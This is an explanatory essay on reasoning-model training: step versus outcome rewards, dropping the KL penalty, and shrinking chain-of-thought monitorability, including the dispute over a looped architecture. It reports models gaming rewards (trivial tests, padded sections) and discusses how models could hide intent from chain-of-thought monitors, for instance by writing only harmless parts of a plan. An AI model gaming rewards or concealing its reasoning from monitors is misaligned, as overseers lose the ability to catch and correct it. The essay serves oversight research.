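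The theorem requires that C be reasonably small, that the true step rewards be among the candidates, and that each state contain everything about the past that affects the future. "No more difficult" also allows for factors that grow with H, so going from 10 steps to 100 requires 1,000 times as many attempts for the same guarantee.

The theory makes DeepSeek's success less surprising but doesn't explain it. Language models fit the first assumption poorly. When a model writes text word by word, the state is everything written so far, so different paths never reach the same state. In the 20-step example, C would itself be about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they discuss training on preferences. The theorem also concerns a fixed log, whereas R1-Zero learned from attempts it generated as it trained. For agents that gather their own data, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement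 Learning* (2025) proves that the gap between outcome and step feedback can be exponential, but also gives a more efficient method for environments where the same action in the same state always has the same effect.

Jia and colleagues also make an assumption that matters more for safety. They take the total reward to be the sum of the true step rewards, so anything the designer cares about in a step also affects the total. But a student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6s gets 1/4, which matches the answer key, and loses no marks for the bad step. A model may learn to get right answers just as easily when only its results are rewarded, but that training still wouldn't penalize the bad step.

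### Step-level rewards in 2026

Step-level rewards remain common in research, but mostly alongside a check of the final result. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) presents them as a supplement to outcome checks. One method it covers rewards good reasoning about code only if the finished program is correct. *VeriGate* (2026) also combines step rewards with outcome checks, and warns against using learned step scores as the main reward because models learn to exploit errors in the scores. However, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares several mixtures of step and outcome rewards in small models, notes that outcome rewards can raise accuracy while leaving the reasoning brittle or inconsistent.

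Some of the new work is in fields where a correct final answer isn't enough. *FaithMed* (2026) trains models for medical reasoning and scores each step partly on whether it is faithful to the available evidence. *BioPRM* (2026) trains a checker to judge each step of a biological laboratory protocol. Uesato and colleagues expected roughly this when they recommended outcome feedback where a complete and reliable measure exists and process feedback elsewhere.

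Researchers also increasingly derive step scores from final results, because human step labels are expensive. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a checker only for correctly predicting whether an answer is right, and finds that the checker also gets better at judging steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a step's reward as the probability that the solution so far will lead to a correct answer. By that definition, crossing out the 6s in 16/64 deserves a high score because it gives the correct answer, 1/4, even though the step is invalid. Such a reward may speed up learning, but it no longer depends on whether a person would approve of the step.

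It is harder to establish what the leading companies do. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained its o1 model or the successor, o3. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, people believe that OpenAI uses step-level reward models as well as outcome rewards, but they infer this from its published research and a description of o1.

### Rewarding steps without rewarding their consequences

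A model rewarded for every step can still use one step to make a later reward easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) demonstrated this with a two-step coding task. The model first wrote tests for a program and earned reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote the program and earned reward if it passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output. It earned high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests.

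MONA trains each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also counts the rewards that later steps earn. A model writing tests under MONA therefore gains nothing from making the next step easy, unless the overseer approves of easy tests. In the coding task, the model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote much better programs.

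The overseer's estimate must not depend on what happens afterwards. When Farquhar and colleagues let it depend on later results, the model could again learn to cheat across steps. This requirement rules out several of the automatic methods that derive step scores from results, so the cheaper form of process supervision lacks a property that made the original attractive for safety.

MONA can also reduce performance, because a model won't learn a good strategy if its overseer doesn't recognize the strategy's value. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's models, both for this reason and because they think the risks from current systems are limited. They developed it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

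### Was process supervision ever a safety line?

Safety researchers disagreed in 2025 about what the shift to outcome rewards meant. One argued that their community had earlier agreed to prioritize process-based training, but abandoned that position when outcome-based training performed better. Earlier written statements support this view. Anthropic had suggested that limiting training to process-oriented learning might be the simplest way to address many safety problems, and Lightman and colleagues called process supervision "inherently safer". The researcher said competition was not the only reason for the change, since models' reasoning had not yet become opaque and their reward hacking was often visible in it. But he expected developers to abandon other safety constraints when doing so improved capabilities and posed no immediate serious danger.

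Rohin Shah, senior author on *MONA*, replied that labs had hardly held this position in the first place. He recalled perhaps five to ten people at Google DeepMind, out of thousands of employees, who favoured process-based training for safety. At OpenAI, he said, many people preferred outcome rewards for safety reasons, because they didn't want training to put pressure on the chain of thought. He had never objected to outcome rewards for short tasks with checkable answers. He was concerned about long tasks with no clear measure of success, and he thought the choice of rewards for those was still open.

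These are recollections, and Shah's account of OpenAI comes from outside the company. But the two views are partly compatible. Published documents show that prominent developers saw safety advantages in process supervision, but none of these documents commits them to using it. If many at OpenAI considered outcome rewards safer, moving to them wouldn't have felt like giving up a safeguard, even if it had the same effect on whether anyone checked the steps.

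Of the four possible outcomes, "weakened" fits the published research best. Step-level rewards are still in use, but they usually supplement a check of the result, and many no longer represent human judgment. Researchers have kept using them to choose among finished answers, where even DeepSeek found them effective. DeepSeek's decision looks more like "dropped", but R1 had never depended on the constraint, so the company was rejecting a method that hadn't proved worthwhile in its own training. It is not public whether OpenAI, which announced the negative tax, adopted process supervision in its main models, let alone abandoned it. The case is therefore fair evidence that a performance advantage in one use may not carry over to another, but only weak evidence about what a company does when an advantage it has relied on disappears.

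## What happened to the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without judging its reasoning steps, but it kept another constraint, the KL penalty. This penalty lowers the reward when the model's outputs become less like those of a reference model, which is an earlier version of the same model. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Developers of early AI assistants used the penalty to get better results from training on human feedback. It can also make a model safer, because staying close to a model of human writing leaves less room for reward hacking. From 2025, many developers of reasoning models removed the penalty, and several others kept it but changed what it does.

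### How the penalty works

Let π be the model in training and π_ref the reference model, each of which gives every possible answer y a probability. The divergence between them is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) × ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as π favours answers that are unlikely under the reference. Training then maximises

E[r] − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

Here E[r] is the expected reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) gives this objective in slightly different notation. Its reference is the model just after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate sample answers.

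The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of π*, the objective is β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Suppose the reference model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The first earns no reward and the second earns a reward of 1. At β = 1, the second answer's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27, while the first stays at 0.9. After rescaling, the second answer's probability is 0.23. At β = 0.1, its weight is 0.1 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2,203, and its probability is 0.9996. A model that always gave the second answer would have a divergence of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 from the reference model. Its penalty would be 2.3 at β = 1, which is more than the reward, but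 only 0.23 at β = 0.1.

### Why early assistants used it

In RLHF, people mostly compare ordinary answers, so the reward model has little basis for scoring gibberish and may give some of it a high score by accident. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 to a string of nonsense that the reference model produces once in a billion answers, and 0 to everything else. At β = 0.1, the best policy produces that string only about once in 45,000 answers, but at β = 0.01 it produces almost nothing else.

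A strong enough penalty therefore keeps the text fluent and limits how much a model can gain from errors in the reward. These errors can also favor subtler faults than gibberish. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) gives the examples of superficially polite or needlessly long answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI studied this problem in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised against the smaller ones. As optimisation went on, the small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, and it resembles the gap that Bai and colleagues found between their two reward models. In the OpenAI experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting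 point, but it didn't improve the large model's score at any given distance. So even for a flawed reward, the penalty may have been a convenient safeguard that early stopping could replace.

### Why developers of reasoning models removed it

The penalty became less useful and more of an obstacle in training reasoning models. When a program checks a model's final answer against a key, the reward has fewer errors for the model to exploit, so the penalty has less to prevent. The penalty also discourages some of the behavior that training is meant to produce. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Ring-Zero* that a pretrained model rarely writes step-by-step derivations, because the words that begin them have very low probabilities. Training has to make those words much more likely, and the penalty discourages that increase.

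The traditional way of applying the penalty can also discourage long reasoning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that developers usually subtracted it from the reward, whereas DeepSeek's algorithm adds it separately to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, subtracting a penalty at every token may implicitly penalise length. For example, if the divergence averages 0.05 per token and β is 0.001, a 200-token answer loses 0.01 points, while a 20,000-token answer loses a full point, which cancels the reward for being correct.

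In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters with the penalty in the reward, with it in the loss, and without it. The version without the penalty trained most stably and had the best average score on three mathematics and science benchmarks. They added that the penalty slowed training, used computation that could have gone towards raising the reward, and gave them more settings to tune. Their reward was unusually dependable because they had excluded proofs and multiple-choice questions as too hard to check by rule.

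Removing the penalty didn't make the larger model forget what it knew. After training without it, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 84.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, up from 83.3 for the pretrained model. With a tenth of the training steps, it also slightly outscored a model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base. But the two teams used different algorithms, so we can't tell from that result how much removing the penalty helped.

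The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a penalty weight of β = 0.001, then continuing from that point both with the same penalty and without one. The reference was still the model from before the first stage, and the penalty pulled the new model back towards it until the divergence was nearly zero, undoing what the model had learned. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's results, reports that the model's competition mathematics score levelled off with the penalty, and that Skywork's developers therefore trained without it.

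According to the survey, the training methods DAPO, Dr. GRPO and SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo model also omitted the penalty and still achieved strong results. Two other projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept it and also reported substantial improvements. These comparisons are between whole projects, so they show that developers could do without the penalty but not that removing it caused the gains.

In some experiments, removing the penalty made little difference. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) compared three reward schemes with and without it and found only small gaps in performance. A developer could still remove it to avoid running the reference model on every answer, or keep it but reduce its weight, β. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model trained with β = 0.0001 performed better and wrote longer answers than one trained with β = 0.001.

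A published formula that includes the penalty is weak evidence that the penalty was used in training. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason using software tools, includes the penalty in its training objective but sets its coefficient to 0.0, which disables it.

### Training runs that collapsed without it

Other teams found they needed the penalty even with rule-based rewards. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how far apart two objects are. Training easily collapsed without a penalty, and a coefficient of just 0.0001 fixed this. They suggest this may be specific to this kind of problem.

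That small penalty stabilised training, but it was too weak to stop the model from hacking a badly designed reward. Liao and colleagues rewarded one version of the model for describing what it observed before answering, but it sometimes left out the observation. When they added a reward for length, the model began adding empty sections to earn it.

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA defended the penalty, which others had removed. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU hours with β = 0.0001. Their main concern was entropy collapse, in which a model's answers to a question become nearly identical. This is a problem for DeepSeek's algorithm, which gets no training signal from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. The penalty slowed the collapse, but so did DAPO's rule that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, and so did an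 adjustable bonus for variety. The team used the penalty and DAPO's rule together.

Liu and colleagues argued that removing the penalty suits raw pretrained models, whereas theirs could already reason well. Other results don't fit this explanation. Skywork's developers also started from a capable reasoning model, and the penalty held it back. Tang and colleagues started from raw pretrained models and needed the penalty. When they removed it in a test on a model with 104 billion parameters, its answers lost their variety and the reward eventually crashed. At the same time, a gap widened between the probabilities calculated by the program that generated answers and those calculated by the program that trained the model. The two sets should have matched apart from slight differences in rounding.

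The training method may matter more than the starting model. Hu and colleagues updated their model once after each batch of fresh answers. Tang and colleagues made up to 16 updates per batch, with an algorithm designed to amplify unlikely tokens. When they compared three related algorithms, the ones that learned faster were also less stable. If this explanation is right, the penalty now mainly makes up for weaknesses in the training method rather than for a flawed reward, and better methods could remove the need for it. The projects differ in too many other ways to show whether it is right.

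Tang and colleagues used the penalty in the first stage of training, because training was unstable without it, and then removed it. Before the next stage, they collected the model's shortest correct solutions, cut out redundant passages, and trained the original pretrained model to imitate them. This gave them a more stable starting point, and they thought keeping the penalty would needlessly restrict exploration. The trillion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2026 competition then rose from 88.1% to 92.5%, but they had also changed how much weight long answers received, so the rise doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

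### A reference model that moves

Several teams that kept the penalty changed the reference model instead. DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Training lasted 10,400 steps, so the original pretrained model served as the reference for less than 4% of it. DeepSeek said it did this because a model may move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and updating the reference balances exploration against stability. Tang and colleagues also replaced their reference every 400 steps while they used the penalty.

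The NVIDIA team replaced its reference model when progress stalled or validation scores fell. Without these resets, the penalty could come to dominate the training objective and leave the model little room to improve. In one case the model's score on programming problems dropped sharply, and a reset restored progress. The team also cleared the optimiser's running averages at each reset, so it is hard to say how much of the recovery came from the new reference.

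The example with two answers shows what resets do. At β = 1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the second answer by e. If the result becomes the new reference, the next round multiplies them by e again:

| Rounds of training | Probability of the second answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.94 |

A moving reference limits how much the model can change in each round, but not how much it can change in total. Five rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.2. With enough rounds at the same β, the second answer's probability gets as close to 1 as the developer likes.

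In theory, two answers with the same reward keep their original ratio of probabilities through every reset, because each round multiplies both probabilities by the same amount. A readable solution should therefore stay more likely than an equally correct but unreadable one, if it started out that way. Real training is less exact. If a model drifts by chance towards mixing two languages, the next reset makes that habit part of the reference, and the penalty then helps to preserve it. Nobody has shown that resets caused the language mixing in R1-Zero, but the penalty didn't prevent it.

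Reinforcement learning researchers used a moving reference long before reasoning models, to stop any single update from changing the model too much. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) calls this standard practice and traces it to work from 2010. Developers who reset the reference keep the formula of the RLHF penalty, and it still stabilises training, but it no longer ties the model to its human-like starting point.

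### Does the penalty survive where rewards are unreliable?

If the penalty makes up for errors in the reward, developers will probably keep it where they can't check answers by rule. Some practice fits this. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a small study of AI-assisted peer review, aims to align reviews with the long-term impact of scientific papers, which is much harder to assess than an arithmetic answer. It uses the penalty with a fixed reference and a coefficient of 0.1, explicitly to prevent over-optimisation.

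| Work | Task | Coefficient (β) | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReviewGuard* | Peer review | 0.1 | Fixed |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, for R1-Zero | Mathematics, code, logic | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps |
| Tang and colleagues, first stage | Mathematics | 0.0001 | Replaced every 400 steps |
| Liu and colleagues | Mathematics, code, science, puzzles | 0.0001 | Replaced when progress stalled |
| Liao and colleagues | Questions about videos | 0.0001 | Fixed |
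| Hu and colleagues | Mathematics and reasoning | 0 | None |

The coefficients aren't strictly comparable, because the projects scale their rewards and apply the penalty differently. Still, the difference of 100 to 1,000 times is large enough to suggest that a penalty must be much stronger to guard against an unreliable reward than to stabilize training, although one small study can't establish a pattern.

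Other evidence makes the prediction less convincing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested some especially unreliable rewards, which are based on the model's own certainty instead of any check on its answers, so a model can raise them by becoming more certain even when it is wrong. With β = 0.005, the penalty slowed the rise in certainty and the loss of variety but only moderately reduced the collapse. *Self-Aligned Reward* combines a reward that isn't directly linked to accuracy with a check for correct answers, and removing the penalty there changed performance little.

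In the second reinforcement learning stage for R1, DeepSeek used human-preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. It says it kept most settings from the first stage, when the penalty's coefficient was 0.001. If those settings included the penalty, DeepSeek didn't trust it to control reward hacking and limited the model's exposure to the reward instead. This is similar to early stopping, which worked about as well as the penalty in the OpenAI experiments.

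The later training of Tang and colleagues' model may be a counterexample. As the problems became harder, they found rule-based checks unreliable and switched to a language model as judge. They don't say when they switched, but if they used the judge after the first stage, they were training against a learned reward with no penalty. The judge could compare answers with the correct one, so it was probably harder to fool than a model that predicts human preferences.

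The prediction therefore explains only part of what developers do. Some keep a penalty despite having reliable rewards, because their training is unstable without it. Where rewards are unreliable, a weak penalty may not help much, and a developer who recognises this can limit the training instead. Most of this evidence comes from openly described research projects, and it does not show what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do when training their main models.

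### Did removing the penalty make models less safe?

Training a model to reason can weaken its earlier safety training. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reviews evidence that further training can degrade a model's safeguards and that reasoning ability and safety are negatively correlated. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that reasoning models suppress refusals even when they should refuse. It suggests that certain attention heads, which pass information between positions in a text, may weaken the internal signals that lead to a refusal. Neither finding isolates the effect of the KL penalty, because the models also received new data and new rewards, either of which could have weakened their safeguards.

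The experiments that isolated the penalty mainly measured performance. Hu and colleagues compared benchmark scores and answer lengths, and Skywork's developers compared divergence and a mathematics score. These results can justify removing the penalty to improve reasoning, but they can't show whether it also protected something the benchmarks didn't measure.

The penalty may not have protected much, because it can only preserve what the reference model already does. Hu and colleagues, DeepSeek with R1-Zero, and Tang and colleagues all started from pretrained models without first fine-tuning them on sample answers, so a penalty would have kept their models close to a text predictor rather than a trained assistant. Even when the reference model is safety-trained, the penalty directly limits changes only on the questions used in training, because developers calculate the divergence on those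 questions. If they are all mathematics problems, the penalty doesn't directly limit changes in how the model responds to a request for help with a crime, though it might limit them indirectly by keeping the model's parameters from changing as much.

*ThinkSafe* uses the same measure of divergence to restore safety after reasoning training. The reasoning model generates its own safe answers, with some prompting to refuse, and is then trained on those that pass a safety filter. The paper argues theoretically that, of all the distributions containing only accepted answers, the model's own filtered output diverges least from what the model already does. Learning from another model's safe answers would usually require a larger change and could damage reasoning more, although the paper cautions that divergence alone doesn't determine performance. In this method, safety comes from the filter, and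 staying close to the starting point protects the model's ability to reason.

Researchers could test whether the penalty itself protects safety by training copies of a safety-trained model on the same mathematics problems, one with a fixed reference and one with no penalty, and comparing how often each refuses harmful requests. A third copy with a moving reference would show whether resets reduce any protection that the fixed reference provides.

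## What is happening to readable chains of thought?

A developer can remove the KL penalty by setting one number to zero, but written reasoning is harder to give up because it makes up for a limit in the network. Almost all leading language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers and can do only a limited amount of computation between one word and the next. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues argued that this limit is a main reason people can oversee a model by reading its chain of thought. By December 2026, the newest models needed written reasoning less, and both OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that models were getting harder to monitor.

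### Why hard problems had to be worked out in text

A transformer runs the text through its layers once to choose the next word. Each layer can use what the lower layers have computed for the current word and earlier ones, but nothing from the layers above it. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only as a word, which the model writes and then reads on its next pass.

If each layer can do one step of a calculation, a model with 100 layers can do at most 100 steps in a row before it writes something. A calculation of 1,000 steps that each depend on the previous one takes at least ten passes, so the model has to put some intermediate results into words. Korbak and colleagues compare this text to working memory. The limit on steps made written reasoning valuable for hard problems, and the text let anyone checking the model see part of its work.

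A chain of thought is an incomplete sample of a model's reasoning, because the model also does some reasoning that it doesn't write down. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish two reasons why a chain of thought may reveal misbehaviour. The model may need to write out its reasoning to succeed at a task, or it may do so out of habit when it could succeed without it. The first reason is a firmer basis for monitoring, because training can change a habit without making the model less capable.

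They thought the most serious dangers, such as a model sabotaging its developer while avoiding detection, would probably take enough planning to require written reasoning. But they expected fewer tasks to require it as models became able to do more reasoning without writing it down. If they are right, the performance benefit of written reasoning should shrink as models grow.

### How developers could lose it

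Korbak and colleagues described several ways a chain of thought could become less informative. One is increased use of reinforcement learning. If developers reward only correct results, nothing in the reward keeps the text in readable English, and models in small experiments had already drifted away from it.

Grading the chain of thought could also make it a less accurate record of how the model reasons. A developer might want the reasoning to be shorter, more polite or free of offensive content, and the model could learn to write text that meets the standard without changing how it reasons. Process supervision carries the same risk. Even grading only the answers can affect the written reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. Across training runs, engineers who use the chain of thought to find and fix visible flaws may end up keeping models whose flaws don't show in the text.

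The last way is a new architecture that lets a model do long calculations internally. Such a model might not need to write out any of its reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model. They also asked developers to explain any decision to release a model whose new architecture made its reasoning unreadable. The explanation would go in the system card, the safety document that companies publish with a new model. They didn't ask developers to preserve monitorability in every case, because they thought some forms of process supervision might improve a model's conduct enough to justify a small loss.

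### OpenAI's rule against grading the reasoning

Suppose a coding model cheats on its tests and writes in its chain of thought that it is going to. If the developer deducts points whenever a monitor finds such a sentence, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing the sentence. A grader that reads only the chain of thought can't distinguish between the two.

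OpenAI's rule is meant to avoid this. According to Pachocki, the company rewards the result of the reasoning and doesn't supervise the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. It also gives the model no incentive to reveal one, so the rule protects the reasoning whether or not it shows what the model intends.

Pachocki gives the same reason for hiding the text from users. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it showed users the answers but not the full chain of thought. If users could read everything, the company might face pressure to make the reasoning look respectable, and would then have to train on it. In a footnote he adds that OpenAI also wanted to prevent distillation, in which someone trains one model on another's outputs, but that monitorability was the bigger priority. However, he wrote this two years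 after the release.

Protection against copying has since become more prominent. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, presents protecting exact reasoning as a safety measure, since a copied model could acquire dangerous cybersecurity skills without the original's safeguards. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the company's own testers extracted protected reasoning in 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and in 0.2% on its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei, a blogger, objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong.

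OpenAI can still read the chains of thought it hides, but others can check less. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no access to the chains of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, so it had to use an older model as the baseline for how often Astra wrote about being tested.

OpenAI has also broken its rule by accident. It disclosed that it had graded chains of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that it had found no clear loss of monitorability. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Pachocki writes that the rule is also getting harder to follow, because models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise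 many of those.

### What recurrent depth changes

Recurrent depth lets a model do more work between words by using some of its layers several times. A model built this way is also called a looped transformer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, describes the basic operation, which a hypothetical model with 100 layers can illustrate:

1. The text passes once through the lowest 30 layers.
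2. The result passes through the middle 40 layers. Their output goes back to the start of the same 40 layers, which process it again, and then a third time.
3. The final result passes through the top 30 layers, which choose the next word.

The model has run 30 + 3 × 40 + 30 = 180 layers of computation with the parameters of 100 layers. It wrote nothing between the three passes through the middle 40 layers, so nobody can read the intermediate results as text.

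Each word now takes 1.8 times as much computation, but the model may need fewer words. Without the loop, 1,000 words of reasoning take 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 layer runs. With it, 300 words take 300 × 180 = 54,000, or 46% fewer. The loop reduces computation in this example as long as the model writes fewer than about 555 words. Part of the benefit then comes from the model writing down less of its reasoning.

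A loop can also improve a model's performance without making the model larger. Kahn reports that in some studies looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computation. Those results are about the technique in general, and the reduction for Astra could be quite different.

Redwood Research has proposed a way to measure how much a model can do out of sight. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines the measure as the longest chain of elementary calculations that doesn't pass through text of the kind the model learned to write in pretraining. For a standard transformer it is roughly

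layers × (4 × log₂(width) + log₂(context length) + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. The width is how many numbers represent each token inside the network, and the context length is how many tokens the model can read at once. With 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Applying the same rough formula to some variations gives:

| Hypothetical model | Opaque depth |
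|---|---|
| Standard, 100 layers | 8,600 |
| Twice as wide | 9,000 |
| Middle 40 layers used three times | 15,480 |
| Passes on its internal state instead of words for 1,000 steps | 8,600,000 |

Making the model wider hardly changes the depth, but adding the loop nearly doubles it. The last model is a latent reasoner. It feeds its internal state into the next step, where an ordinary model would feed in a word, so its depth keeps growing as long as it reasons. A looped model still has to produce a word after a certain number of passes, and how worrying it is depends on that number.

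### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, days before Astra's release, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in the model. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, warned that the shift could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", Tech Brew reported. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a standards organisation, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

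Pachocki replied that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and several OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the loop to keep the model's reasoning readable. They didn't deny using the technique. Pachocki wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". TNW (2026) pointed out that people on both sides had written about the problem together fourteen months earlier. Korbak's co-authors included Pachocki, Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, another critic.

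Redwood Research considers doubling depth through loops equivalent to years of normal growth, because ordinary transformers have barely deepened in recent years. A factor of two is still tiny compared with what a latent reasoner could do. Pachocki's figure rules out the worst interpretation of the news report but doesn't show that the change was negligible.

It also didn't address what worried many of the critics, because OpenAI can limit only its own loops. According to Kahn, several critics were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, since other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made this point to Pachocki and asked him to lead work on an industry standard.

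### What OpenAI found in Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial drop in monitorability. In the tests, Astra did a task and a second model answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The second model saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or all of these.

The monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning when given only the reasoning, and generally did worse when given everything together. It did better on Astra when given only the actions. OpenAI traced most of the difference to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed and were sometimes almost empty. The gap largely closed in some tests when Astra wrote more, but remained in others, including one on destructive actions.

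OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Low scores are reassuring because a model that can't adjust its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. In March 2026, no model OpenAI tested scored above 15.4%. Six months later, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

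A model can follow such instructions without wanting to deceive anyone, and OpenAI stressed that its most worrying results came from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text. So the old argument for monitoring still seems to hold to some extent for tasks Astra can't do without writing down its reasoning. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that this protects as much as OpenAI suggests, because a model could use written notes for the harmless parts of a plan and never write down the incriminating part.

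### Does greater ability explain the drop?

Korbak, who had joined OpenAI since the 2025 paper, attributed Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence. He ruled out direct training pressure on the reasoning and the change in architecture. OpenAI makes a narrower claim in the system card. It is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the rise in controllability, but it doesn't say the same about Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning.

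The ability to solve problems without written steps rose sharply. AISI measures it by the hardest mathematics problems a model can solve this way, rated by how long a strong competition student would need for them. *Astra is hard to monitor* puts the result expected from Astra's general ability at 5 to 9 minutes, but AISI's estimate at release was about 30 minutes. The essay concludes that something besides ordinary progress had changed. One suggested explanation is that pretraining data now includes many discussions of how companies monitor AI reasoning.

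AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the test problems in training, which would inflate the estimate and explain part of the jump. That wouldn't explain the rise in controllability, though. The essay also notes that OpenAI found in March that reinforcement learning reduced controllability, whereas in Astra it rose as this training went on. OpenAI acknowledged the change and said it was still looking for the cause.

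Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of the explanation. Ability and architecture may also be linked rather than rival causes. If a loop lets Astra solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning, the architecture has contributed to the jump in ability that OpenAI blames.

OpenAI's later research supports this possibility. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang, Low and colleagues, including Pachocki, studied how monitorability is affected by pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. They tracked controllability and ability without written reasoning as stand-ins for monitorability.

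Better pretraining and some architectural changes increased how much models could do without writing out their reasoning. Wang and colleagues measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. As perplexity fell, models could do more without writing, which left less to monitor. This is hard to avoid because pretraining aims to predict text well. A developer that avoided looped architectures could still lose some monitorability with each better model.

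Reinforcement learning and model-written text could raise controllability. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) cites these results and adds that models trained on the reasoning of a more controllable model became more controllable themselves. Developers often train new models on the outputs of old ones, so a company could pass on controllability without intending to. In the paper's own experiments, training models to adopt a harmless-looking persona was enough to make them harder to monitor.

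Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) had been much more reassuring, finding that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time seemed to do little harm to monitorability.

### Beyond OpenAI

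AISI tests models from several developers before release. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode unless developers intervened. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties it tracked were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

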